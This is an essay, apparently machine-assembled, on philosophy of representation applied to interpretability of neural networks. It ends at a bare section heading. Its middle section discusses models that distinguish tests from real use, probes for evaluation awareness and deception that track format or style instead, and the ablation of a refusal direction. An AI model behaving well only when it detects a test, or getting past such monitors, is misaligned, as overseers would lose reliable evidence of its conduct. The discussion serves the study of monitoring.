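# What the internal representations of neural networks are about

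## What is being asked when we ask what a representation is about

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical weights, set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained network does from the computations inside it. This is difficult because people specify how models learn but not what they learn, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. Much of the work consists of finding an item inside the network and naming what it stands for. When researchers say that a network represents the truth of a sentence, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge, they are claiming that something inside the network is about something else, in the way a map is about a coastline.

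Chat models usually decline harmful requests, and in 2024 Arditi and colleagues looked for the internal cause. They found one candidate direction in several open models, removed it, saw refusals of harmful prompts disappear, and checked that scores on general capability tests changed little. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the study as an example of good evidence. The direction might represent refusal, or it might represent that the request is harmful, with refusal following further downstream. It could also affect refusal without being about anything, as a light switch affects a room. Removing the direction would end refusals in all three cases. Arditi and colleagues claim in their title only that the direction mediates refusal, which is a weaker, causal claim.

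### What researchers measure and change

When a language model processes a text, each layer of the network turns the words so far into a long list of numbers, called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction is a way of moving through that space, and every point lies some distance along it.

A probe is a small model that learns to predict a label, say "deceptive" or "truthful", from activations. In its usual linear form, which *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) sets out for the case of deception, the prediction is

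P(deceptive | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w a list of learned weights, b a constant, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. A simpler recipe skips the learning. Average the activations over the deceptive examples, average them over the truthful ones, and subtract: w = μ(deceptive) − μ(truthful). Either way w is itself a direction, and phrases such as "the deception direction" often refer to something of this kind.

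An intervention changes the activations while the model runs, for example by deleting the part that lies along a direction, to see how the output changes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of items and rewrites activations as sums of a few of them. People then label each item, typically by looking at the texts on which it is active. Barez and colleagues date the use of this method on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

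A successful probe shows that activations predict a label, and a successful intervention shows that changing them alters what the model does, but neither result yet shows what the activations are about.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" makes it easy to confuse what is inside a network with what it represents. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, found that two founding papers of mechanistic interpretability each use the word in both senses. For Olah and colleagues (2020), features are mostly inside the network, where weights connect them and early layers contain them. But the same paper also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are outside the network. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use "feature" for things a neuron responds to, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but at some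 points they use it for a direction in activation space.

Philosophers of mind distinguish a representation's *vehicle* from its *content*. The vehicle is the internal item that does the representing, such as a neuron's firing rate in a brain, or a direction or pattern of activations in a network. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a dog's head, a curve, or the fact that Paris is the capital of France. It is clearest to use "feature" only for the internal item, the candidate vehicle, and to call the thing in the world by its own name.

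The distinction between vehicles and content separates two kinds of research. Researchers studying vehicles ask whether a network encodes curves in single neurons or in directions, and at which layer. Those studying content might ask whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things (Williams's example), and more precision about the layer won't answer that question. Experimental work has begun to use the distinction. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a study of moving internal states from one model into another, uses it to limit its causal claim. A state may well have effects in its new network even if nobody knows what, if anything, it represents there.

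One reader of Williams's post replied that the double use of "feature" is probably too entrenched to stop, and that a subtler ambiguity is more confusing, between features that researchers find by their local statistics and features that they find by their effect on the whole computation. The point is fair, because separating vehicle from content clarifies the question of what a feature represents but doesn't settle whether to answer it with statistics or effects.

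### Two senses of "about"

The word "about" is also ambiguous. Philosophers of mind ask how a physical state comes to be about anything, while philosophers of language usually take a sentence's meaning as given and ask what topic it concerns. Claims about neural networks raise both questions.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) asks what makes a given representation represent cats, and not dogs or cat-shaped things. For a direction in a language model, the paper suggests that the answer might lie in the direction's relation to the model's inputs, to its outputs, to its training examples, or to other representational vehicles. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) shows why the choice is hard with an example from neuroscience. Certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark patch at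 a particular angle. Such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects in the world, or a small element of a visual texture. If reliable correlation is enough for representation, the cell plausibly represents all three.

Suppose somebody has solved that problem, and a certain state has the content *the pavement is wet*. We can still ask what that content is about. It is surely about the pavement, but is it also about the street, of which the pavement is a part, or about rain, the usual cause? Facts about neurons or training cannot answer this, because the same question arises for the same sentence in a newspaper. The question concerns the content's *subject matter*, the topic it addresses, as distinct from the claim made about that topic. "The pavement is wet" and "The pavement is dry" are opposite claims about the same subject matter. To know whether the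 first is also about the street or the rain, we need to know when one topic includes another, and whether a statement about one thing is ever thereby also about its causes or consequences.

These two questions are easily confused. A researcher may show that a feature represents wet pavement, note that wet pavement generally means rain, and conclude that the feature is about rain. The experiment supports only the first step. The conclusion also depends on an unstated principle about topics that may be false.

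### A feature on a wet street

To make these questions definite, suppose a language model reads short reports about one street. Each day, rain falls with probability 0.3 and, independently, a sprinkler runs with probability 0.1. The pavement is wet if and only if at least one of these happens. The reports are normally true, and each gives enough information to determine whether the pavement is wet, though not always explicitly. One says that it poured until noon, another that the sprinkler ran under a clear sky, and another that the pavement was soaked. A researcher finds a feature in the model that fires (its activation rises above some threshold) exactly when the report implies that the pavement is wet.

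Is the feature about rain, about wet pavement, or about words for wetness?

Each answer has some support. Rain is the more common of the two causes, and every report of rain makes the feature fire. Wet pavement fits the pattern of firing without exception. The case for words is that the model only takes in and produces text, so the feature may track only a family of expressions ("poured", "soaked", "the sprinkler ran") that tend to be followed by similar words.

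The perfect fit with wet pavement is weaker evidence than it looks that the feature is about wet pavement. In this street, a feature that fits *the pavement is wet* fits *it rained or the sprinkler ran* and *this report is one of those that imply wet pavement* just as well. The same record of firings therefore supports three different contents.

The candidates differ over what would count as a mistake. On a day when only the sprinkler runs, the feature fires. This is a mistake if its content is that it rained, but not if its content is that the pavement is wet. The feature also fires when a reporter invents a downpour on a dry day, which is a mistake if it concerns the pavement but not if it concerns the words on the page. Any state with content must be able to misrepresent, and a list of the occasions on which the feature fired does not show which firings were mistakes. The question about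 topics is also open, because even if the content is *the pavement is wet*, that does not settle whether the feature is about rain.

### Why monitors need an answer

Suppose someone uses the feature to trigger an umbrella reminder. While the sprinkler seldom runs, the reminder is mostly right. Then the owner starts watering every morning, and the reminder goes off on clear days. The model hasn't changed, but the feature is now less correlated with rain.

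People who build safety monitors for AI systems face the same risk with more at stake. They would like to detect evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, because a test is worthless if the model behaves well only when it detects one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage, and that the effects on behaviour have so far been modest. But tests also differ from ordinary use in other ways, such as often being multiple-choice.

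Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined whether a probe of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, detected awareness of being tested or only the layout of a benchmark. Devbunova trained a typical probe to distinguish standard benchmark questions from the opening messages of real chats, with the lengths matched. It flagged 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the chats. Another model then rewrote chat messages into benchmark layouts, such as a question with four options, while keeping the original request. The probe flagged 94.5% of the rewritten messages. A formal, academic tone alone had almost no effect, and the probe flagged none of the conversational items from a dialogue test set. It had learned to detect benchmark layout, so anyone who relied on it to detect awareness of being tested would have been badly misled.

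Devbunova trained a new probe on data in which layout no longer correlated with the label. False alarms on rewritten chats fell to 7.2%, and the probe flagged every conversational test item. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes this as recovering a genuine signal of context. That seems too strong, because the conversational "tests" were opening lines from dialogues in a single collection, which Devbunova calls a proxy. A probe could learn to recognise that collection without detecting anything about being tested.

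Interventions raise the same difficulty. Anthropic inhibited "evaluation awareness" representations in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and saw modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. It considered two explanations. The model may behave worse when it does not represent its situation as a possible test, in which case the tests understate the danger in real use. Or representing a possible test may be part of how the model recognises attempts at misuse, and would protect real users too. The blogger thezvi remarks in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the misuse explanation should not be so hard to test. Until someone tests it, a safety assessor cannot tell from the label "evaluation awareness" whether the tests understate the danger.

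It is easy to list what else a representation that seems to be about deception might be about. On the standard philosophical view, as Williams and colleagues explain, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief. Jokes, fiction, role play and honest error all produce falsehoods without deceit. Gupta and colleagues ran two existing deception probes on harmless text of this kind: open sarcasm, answers in the character of a medieval peasant, and a deceptive line that the model only had to recite or translate. The probes often flagged this text as deceptive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, also report false alarms on honest answers, yet they conclude that the contrasting instructions used to build such probes capture deceptive intent. If so, it is puzzling that a probe would flag a translation of someone else's lie, though probes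 built from different instructions may well differ here.

High scores do not show that a probe detects deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, notes that deception probes score above 0.96 on clean benchmarks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but do badly when the data shift. In Kumar's own experiments on Google's Gemma 3 models, training on text in varied styles brought the average score back to about 0.98 on styles absent from the training data. Kumar concludes that the original training data had been too narrow, and the recovery supports this. But varying the style removes only the correlation between deception and style. A probe that responds to false statements, regardless of who makes them or why, could pass that test and still classify the translator as deceptive.

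## The views that information or use decides

According to the information view, a state inside a system is about whatever it carries information about. Part of the view's appeal is that information needs no interpreter. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age whether or not anyone counts them, so a theory that starts from information does not assume what it sets out to explain. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the view its most careful form in a 1981 book, which he summarised in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983).

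### Information as certainty

Under Dretske's strict definition, a signal carries the information that p if and only if the probability of p is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The connection must also be lawful, so if two strangers' phones ring together by coincidence, neither ring carries information about the other.

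Requiring less than certainty causes a problem, because a signal could then carry two pieces of information separately without carrying the information that both are true. Suppose a signal only had to make an event 0.9 probable to carry the information that it happened. The signal could make it 0.91 probable that it rained and 0.91 probable that the wind blew, yet the probability that both happened could be below 0.9.

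Chains of information would also break if carrying information required only a probability somewhat below 1. Dretske accepts what he calls the xerox principle: if C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C carries the information that A. For example, a sound carries the information that the doorbell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, so the sound carries that information as well. (Whether the sound is *about* its remote cause is a separate question.) If each of the two links has a probability of 0.91, the probability of A given C can be as low as 0.83, which may be too low to meet the requirement. Dretske also wants information to be good enough for knowledge, and someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red.

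Patrick Suppes, in *Probability and information*, replied that we should expect information to decay along a chain in the real world. He is surely right about noisy systems, and a neural network with dozens of layers may well be one. But if a signal can carry information without making it certain, a signal that carries two pieces of information may not carry their conjunction.

Another worry is that nothing is ever quite certain, in which case no signal carries any information. Dretske answers that we always measure information against a background that we hold fixed. A voltmeter's spring could go slack, but we ignore that possibility when we read the needle. In the street example, the background includes honest reporters, so the feature's firing makes it certain that the pavement is wet. If we allow that reporters might invent downpours, the firing makes nothing certain about the pavement,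 only about the report. Dretske admits that the choice of what to hold fixed is partly arbitrary or pragmatic. In this example, that choice determines whether the feature carries information about the pavement.

The definition also implies that a signal carrying one piece of information carries everything that follows from it by logic or natural law. A signal that carries the information that a figure is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle and not a circle. So when the street feature fires, it carries the information that the pavement is wet, that something in the street is wet, and that it rained or the sprinkler ran. It does not carry the information that it rained, because the probability of rain given wet pavement is 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81. The feature is more informative about the weather when it does not fire, since on those days it certainly did not rain.

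### How much information, and which

Machine-learning researchers usually work with a more forgiving measure, mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. It measures how much learning one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, on average. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For rain R and the feature F,

I(R; F) = H(R) − H(R | F)

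where H(R) is the uncertainty about rain beforehand and H(R | F) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know whether the feature fired. With a 0.3 chance of rain, H(R) is 0.88 bits. On the 63% of days when the feature is silent, no uncertainty remains. On the 37% when it fires, rain has a probability of 0.81, which leaves 0.70 bits. The average remainder is 0.37 × 0.70 = 0.26 bits, so the feature carries 0.88 − 0.26 = 0.62 bits about rain. The same calculation works for the other conditions, assuming again that the reports are true.

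| Condition | Probability beforehand | Probability when the feature fires | Uncertainty beforehand (bits) | Information the feature carries (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pavement is wet | 0.37 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| It rained | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| The sprinkler ran | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

Suppose a feature fires exactly when the pavement is wet, and the pavement is wet exactly when it rained or the sprinkler ran. If any mutual information were enough for aboutness, the feature would be about the sprinkler as well as the rain. Choosing the condition that shares the most information with the feature doesn't settle the matter, because *it rained or the sprinkler ran* ties with *the pavement is wet*. Mutual information also depends on how often things happen. If the sprinkler runs every morning, the pavement is always wet and the feature always fires, so it carries 0 bits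 about rain and 0 bits about wet pavement.

Dretske's more basic objection was that mutual information is an average, and contents cannot be averaged. One message might be that your grandmother has had a stroke, and another that your daughter is getting married. We can average how much information the two messages carry, but not what they tell you. The amount of information also doesn't determine whether a feature indicates rain or no rain, since a feature that fired only on dry days would also carry 0.62 bits about rain. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about vision. Someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will reach to the wrong side, and we would like to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their visual states carry as much information about the scene as before.

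### From information to a single content

Dretske distinguished a state's content from the information it carries, even on his strict definition of information. A state can carry the information that p only if p is true, but a belief that p can be false. Information also nests, so a signal carries far more than any one belief contains. All water contains oxygen, so a signal that carries the information that a liquid is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. But a child can believe that there is water in the glass without having any beliefs about oxygen.

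Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, distinguished two ways of carrying information in order to single out one of the many pieces of information a signal carries. A signal carries the information that something is F in *digital* form if it carries no more specific information about that thing. It carries any less specific information in *analog* form. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information digitally. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because the photograph also shows the amount of coffee and the shape of the cup.

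Dretske's example is a speedometer that can register 100 equally likely speeds, connected to a device that sounds one of four tones to tell a new driver which gear to use. The third tone sounds at every speed from 25 to 49 mph. The speedometer carries about 6.65 bits and the tone only 2. Dretske thinks this loss is the important part, because a system that still distinguishes every speed between 32 and 43 mph has not yet classified anything.

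The street feature is much like the third tone. When a report says that it poured until noon, the feature discards the cause and the time of day. Its digital content is therefore more specific than *something in the street is wet*. But digital form cannot determine whether that content is *the pavement is wet* or *it rained or the sprinkler ran*, because the two are always true together in this street.

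Digital information is still information, so it cannot be false either. Dretske used learning to explain how error is possible. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers gave it the function of carrying that information, and a careless mapmaker can put blue ink where there is no water. He proposed that learning gives structures in the brain their functions. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals until a structure in the child's brain responds to birds. If the child later sees an airplane and says "bird", the structure that developed to carry the information that something is a bird has become active without a bird, and the child has a false belief.

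The oxygen problem arises here too, because every sample used to teach the child the word "water" also contained oxygen. Dretske answers that we can find out what the child has become sensitive to by presenting things that contain oxygen but are not water, such as rust or air. A researcher could test the street feature in the same way, with a report that a burst pipe has flooded the pavement. If the feature fires, *it rained or the sprinkler ran* is probably the wrong content, while *the pavement is wet* remains possible.

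### The disjunction problem

Jerry Fodor, another philosopher of mind, argued that theories of this kind have trouble allowing for error. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, retell his example of somebody whose concept of a zebra becomes active when they see a zebra, and also when they see a cleverly painted mule. We would naturally call the second response a mistake. But since the concept responds to both animals, it tracks *zebra or painted mule*, which is true of the mule. The disjunction problem is that if a state is about whatever sets it off, we can always turn a mistake into a truth by widening the content. In the street example, we can likewise excuse any firing on a sprinkler day by saying that the feature was about rain or sprinklers all along.

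Fodor raised two objections to solving this problem with Dretske's learning period, which counts only what the state responded to in training. He objected first that there is no principled moment at which learning stops. He also argued that a sharp stopping point would not help, because information depends on what would have happened as well as on what did. If the teacher had shown the child an airplane during the lessons, the child would have said "bird" then too, so even during training the structure carried only the information that there was a bird or an airplane. Neural networks usually avoid the first objection, because their training ends on a definite date and their weights then stay fixed. The second still applies to them, because an unusual input that triggers a feature after training would normally have triggered it just before training ended.

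Fodor's own solution is based on which connections between causes and a concept depend on others. Painted mules activate the zebra concept only because zebras do. If zebras stopped activating it, painted mules would too, but zebras would still activate it if painted mules stopped. In the street example, rain sets off the feature only by wetting the pavement. If someone put a roof over the street, rain would no longer set off the feature but wet pavement still would, so by this test the feature is about wet pavement and not rain. But wet pavement sets off the feature only through the words in a report, and those words would still set it off if reporters began to make everything up. The test therefore seems to imply that the feature is about the words rather than the pavement, which is probably not what people mean when they label a feature "wet pavement".

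### Content from use

On the use view, a state is about whatever it must track to explain why the system succeeds by using it. Baker and colleagues separate several ideas that people often conflate under the word "use". A rat in a maze may have brain states that carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it find the cheese. Signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process it much further before it can act on it. Information can also be both useful and easy to read even though nothing downstream ever reads it. Use theorists generally count only information that the system actually uses.

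Ruth Millikan, the philosopher who did most to develop this approach, holds that the important part of the system is the *consumer*, the mechanism that takes up a signal and acts on it. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water to warn others, who then dive. The splash means danger because diving does its job, keeping beavers alive, only when there is danger. It would still mean danger even if nine splashes in ten were false alarms, because the tenth explains why beavers go on diving. Millikan's theory thus allows for error in a way that Dretske's notion of information does not.

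Some philosophers who agree that function fixes content look at the mechanism that produces the signal rather than the consumer that uses it. The standard example is a toad that snaps at flies. Karen Neander, as Goldstein and Levinstein report, holds that the toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving objects, because the function of its visual system is to respond to those. If we look at the consumer, food seems a better answer, since snapping helps the toad only when it catches food. A toad that snaps at a black bead on a string has therefore misrepresented the bead on the consumer view, but not on Neander's.

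If the later layers of the street model use the feature only to advise people about umbrellas, the advice works because it has usually rained when the feature fires. On the use view, the feature is therefore about rain, and it misfires on days when only the sprinkler runs. If the later layers instead use it only to warn people about slippery ground, the feature is about wet pavement, and firing on those days is correct. On the information view, the feature has the same content in both cases because it fires on the same days. The use view has difficulty with a model that does both jobs, because its defenders must either give the feature two contents or decide which job determines its content.

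Nicholas Shea (2018) combines information and use in a theory he calls varitel semantics. On this theory, a component of a system has content when it carries correlational information that helps explain how the system performs a *task function*, which is a robust pattern of behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. The correlation must hold across a range of cases for a single underlying reason, which excludes coincidences. Shea also allows a system to exploit other relations, such as the structural resemblance between a map and a place. In either case, the content depends on the relation the system exploits to perform its task.

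### Harding's conditions for language models

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned ideas of this kind into conditions that researchers can test. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs if it carries information about that property, the model uses this information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks that different theories can share, not as a definition of representation.

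For the information condition, Harding asks whether one can train a probe whose average loss (a measure of error that also penalises misplaced confidence) on unseen inputs is below some threshold. A low loss guarantees high mutual information because, on average, a probe's loss cannot be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. The best possible probe for rain that reads only the street feature would give rain a probability of 0 when the feature does not fire and 0.81 when it does. Its loss would be the 0.26 bits calculated above, and its yes-or-no guesses would be right on 93% of days. The probe would succeed on most thresholds, so the feature meets the information condition for rain as well as for wet pavement.

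Researchers test whether a model uses information by removing it and seeing whether the model does worse at its task. But nobody knows how the later layers read the property from the activations. Harding therefore requires a change that makes every successful and plausible probe less certain, where plausible might mean linear and no larger than necessary. The change must also leave everything else in the activations alone, which is hard. In one of her examples, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children ... at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". It might be representing both which nouns are singular and how the sentence fits together, and an edit aimed at one could disturb the other. Better tools may let researchers separate number from sentence structure, but no tool could make the street feature lose the information that the pavement is wet and keep the information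 that it rained or the sprinkler ran, because the two always occur together.

Harding adds the condition on misrepresentation because she wants to explain failures as well as successes. On her account, an activation is incorrect if it leads the later layers to treat the input as having a property that it lacks. Suppose that BERT, trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", possibly because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If correcting the part of speech inside the model made it accept the sentence, that would be good evidence for this explanation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same conditions to a much smaller circuit, in which an internal variable marks whether two faces show the same expression. When a variant of the network treats two different inputs as the same and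 gives the wrong label, it is natural to say that it misrepresented them, and that this helps to explain the error.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) has nearly the same condition on information as Harding and similar ones on use, but drops the condition on misrepresentation on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing on their own. Harding accepts that an incorrect representation does not always make performance worse. A model that misreads a word can still reach the right verdict by luck, so failure at a task is imperfect evidence of misrepresentation. But it does not follow that a state could have content and be incapable of error, and the possibility of error was a serious problem for the information view.

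A more worrying objection for a general theory is that Harding makes representation relative to a task, which she stipulates. That is reasonable for explaining how a model performs on a particular benchmark. But if the street feature is about rain relative to the task of giving umbrella advice, and about wet pavement relative to the task of giving safety warnings, we still want to know whether either task is the model's own.

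### Training in place of evolution

For beavers and toads, evolution settles which tasks count. In a neural network, the obvious substitute is training, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a configuration of weights has a function for much the same reason a heart does. Both are there because of what they contributed, which for the weights was a lower loss. Mutations are random and training steps are not, but Goldstein and Levinstein do not think this matters, since evolution and training both provide a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. That seems right, since learning in animals does not work by random mutation either, and Shea counts it as a source of functions.

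It is less clear which items inside a network acquire functions in this way. Training changes all the weights together, and some features may be by-products, like the sound a heart makes. To show that the street feature has the function of tracking wet pavement, a researcher would need not only to find the feature in the finished model but also to have evidence that tracking wet pavement helped lower the loss during training.

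Harding points out that developers typically train a language model to predict text and then tune it with a different objective, and that users prompt it to do tasks that nobody optimised it for. If the street feature developed while the model was learning to predict weather reports and now drives the model's advice about umbrellas, it is hard to say which stage determines the feature's content. Harding also observes that selection operates on whole models, because people soon stop using the less successful ones.

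One might also doubt that training a model to predict the next word could give any of its states the function of tracking the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict words, since some grasp of physics would help a model predict the text of a physics textbook. It remains in dispute whether this involves tracking pavements or only the ways people write about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière look to later tuning, for tasks that involve the world itself, as a source of that function.

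### Swampman

On a strictly historical theory of content, an exact duplicate with no history has no states that are about anything. Donald Davidson presented the best-known case in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and resumes work on his papers, but it has never learned anything and evolution did not shape it.

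A network would be a Swampman if its weights came from a random number generator and happened to match those of the trained street model exactly. An ordinary copy would not be one, because its weights come from the original's training. The random network and the trained one would give the same answers and respond identically to every probe and intervention. Yet on a historical theory, only the trained one would have a feature about wet pavement. Many people find that hard to believe. It would also mean that researchers cannot establish what a feature is about by examining the network alone. They would need to know something about its training, which developers often do not disclose.

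Shea accepts this result, but only for Swampman's first moment. As Swampman acts, some of its behaviour helps it to survive and it learns from the results, so it soon acquires task functions and, with them, contents. Shea thinks this is right, because we ascribe content to explain how a system achieves what it has come to do reliably, and at the first moment Swampman has no such record.

The reply works less well for the random network, since its weights are frozen and it cannot learn by changing them. However, people might keep using it because its answers are good, which is a form of the selection among models that Harding mentions. Its feature would then come to be about wet pavement without any change inside the network. This is strange but not absurd, since a stone can also become a doorstop without changing. The history makes no difference to someone who only wants to predict what the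 network will do next, because they can do so equally well for both copies. It does matter for calling a particular firing a mistake, because that requires a standard of correctness, which the network's present structure may not provide.

### Whether language models meet the conditions

Goldstein and Levinstein try to avoid choosing between the theories by taking conditions from several of them and arguing that language models meet each one. On their account, models have internal states that carry information about the world and causally affect the output. These states take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and arose through a process of selection. Their main example is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes recovered the state of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%, and editing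 the activations changed the model's predictions in the expected way. They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Sceptics would need to say which reasonable condition the models fail.

In *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, Wu (2026) suggests that a state may share a great deal of mutual information with something in the world without representing it. Wu's stronger notion of representation also requires that the system's processing be sensitive to what the state is about, and that errors count as failures within the system's own organisation, not just in the judgment of an observer. Wu also argues that the usual theories cannot explain how a system first comes to represent, because Dretske's learning period and the appeal to biological function both presuppose a system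 already organised to do so. This argument seems too strong, since hearts have functions but represent nothing, so an appeal to functions need not presuppose representation. Wu's requirement about error is harder to dismiss. Training uses the loss to correct the network's errors, but afterwards there may be nothing in the network that does this. A defender of historical functions would say that the earlier correction is enough.

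For the question of what a feature is about, the most serious objection to Goldstein and Levinstein's strategy is that a state can meet the conditions of several theories that give it different contents. If the street model advises people about umbrellas, its feature carries information about wet pavement in Dretske's sense, is about rain according to Millikan's consumer test, and is apparently about words according to Fodor's. All three theorists could agree that the feature represents something and still disagree about which of its firings were mistakes. Goldstein and Levinstein can fairly reply that they set out to show only that models represent the world, and they say that exactly what the models represent is still an open question.

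## The views that structure or interpretation decides

A dot on a map stands for a town because of where it lies among the other dots, the rivers and the coast. Several philosophers think the states of a brain or a network are similar, in that no single state has its content on its own. They disagree about whether that content depends on the other states in the system, an interpretation of the system as a whole, facts outside it, or the purposes of the person describing it.

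### Structural correspondence

One condition that Goldstein and Levinstein apply to language models is that their states mirror the structure of what they represent. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, explains this mirroring as a way of assigning internal vehicles to external things that preserves a pattern of relations. Suppose f assigns a thing to each state, R is a relation between states, and R′ is a relation between things. The correspondence holds when, for any states x and y,

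R(x, y) if and only if R′(f(x), f(y))

The two relations can be of different kinds. Each place cell in a rat's hippocampus is most active when the rat is in a certain location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other strongly, so the strength of a connection corresponds to nearness in space. In several models of route planning, the rat runs this network "offline" to find the shortest way to a goal.

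Researchers have found similar correspondences in language models. Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the activations that colour words produce with a standard map that places similar-looking colours close together, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions along which the activations for historical events are ordered roughly by date.

However, correspondences are too easy to find. Suppose the street model has four internal states, where A and B each directly switch on C, and C directly switches on D. In the street, rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and wet pavement makes the ground slippery. If we match "directly switches on" with "directly causes", the four states correspond to the street, with C as wet pavement. But they correspond equally well to a kitchen in which burnt toast and candle smoke each set off an alarm, and the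 alarm wakes a baby. Even within the street, the structure doesn't determine which of A and B is the rain and which is the sprinkler.

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general form of this problem in 1928. We can match the four states with any four objects, such as spoons in a drawer, by defining R′ to hold between exactly those objects whose matching states stand in R. We could exclude this trick by allowing only natural relations, such as causation or distance, but that would not exclude the kitchen, because toast causes alarms to go off just as rain causes pavements to get wet.

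Williams therefore requires that the system *exploit* the correspondence in a way that explains its success at some task. First, the relation between the internal states must affect later processing (causal sensitivity). Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to the colours. Second, how well the system performs must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one (success relevance). Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between some asteroids. The brain may well be sensitive to the distances between its own patterns, but the asteroids don't help explain how the frog catches flies. Similarly, if the street model's job is to warn people about slippery ground, toast doesn't help explain its success.

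The evidence that language models meet both parts is suggestive at best. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found that certain layers change a model's answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw" by adding a particular vector to the activations. When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to produce the right capital there too, such as "Beijing" for China, although in 37% of cases the addition had no effect. This shows that a fixed shift has regular effects, but not that the model compares the points for France and Paris and applies the difference to Poland. Williams suggests this as a possible mechanism but admits that it is speculative.

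Chen and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing success relevance. They found directions in two models that track latitude and longitude, and pushed each city's activations away from those that fit its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that the experiment tested only the match with geography. The models might instead be exploiting a match with the way people write about cities, which itself resembles geography. To decide between the two, a researcher would have to strengthen each match separately and see which helps the model more.

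### Several kinds of vehicle and format

So far the vehicles have been points or states, and the question has been which relations between them matter. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that a language model has several kinds of vehicle, which represent in several formats. One kind is a direction in activation space. Another is the distance between activations, as computed by the model's attention heads, which compare different positions in a text and pass information between them.

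Some of these representations are purely nominal, meaning the relations between the vehicles are unrelated to the relations between their contents. Some ways of numbering words for a model are like this, since words 512 and 513 need not be similar in any way. Others are analogue, meaning the arrangement of the vehicles mirrors an arrangement in the world. Mallory calls a representation structural only if some operation in the network also uses the relations between vehicles to compute with the relations between the things they represent. An attention head does this when it takes the dot product of two vectors, which depends on how closely their directions match. Older recurrent networks compress everything they have read into one vector and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words. If Mallory is right, the same arrangement of vectors could be a structural representation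 in one network and merely analogue in another.

The philosopher Corey Maley argues that analogue and structural representation are the same thing. Mallory rejects this, because one can keep adding dimensions along which vehicles vary without adding any operation that uses those dimensions. But he accepts Maley's criticism of his own earlier requirement that each vehicle have a content of its own, so two features in the same model could both represent wet pavement.

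Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, support at best linear formats, while human language relies on richer ones. According to Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, Klein still thinks that these models can represent complex structures, including causal ones. The two claims are compatible because a linear format can represent a structure that isn't linear, as when a sentence describes a family tree. So we may learn rather little about the content of a model's states from a finding about their format.

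### Conceptual role

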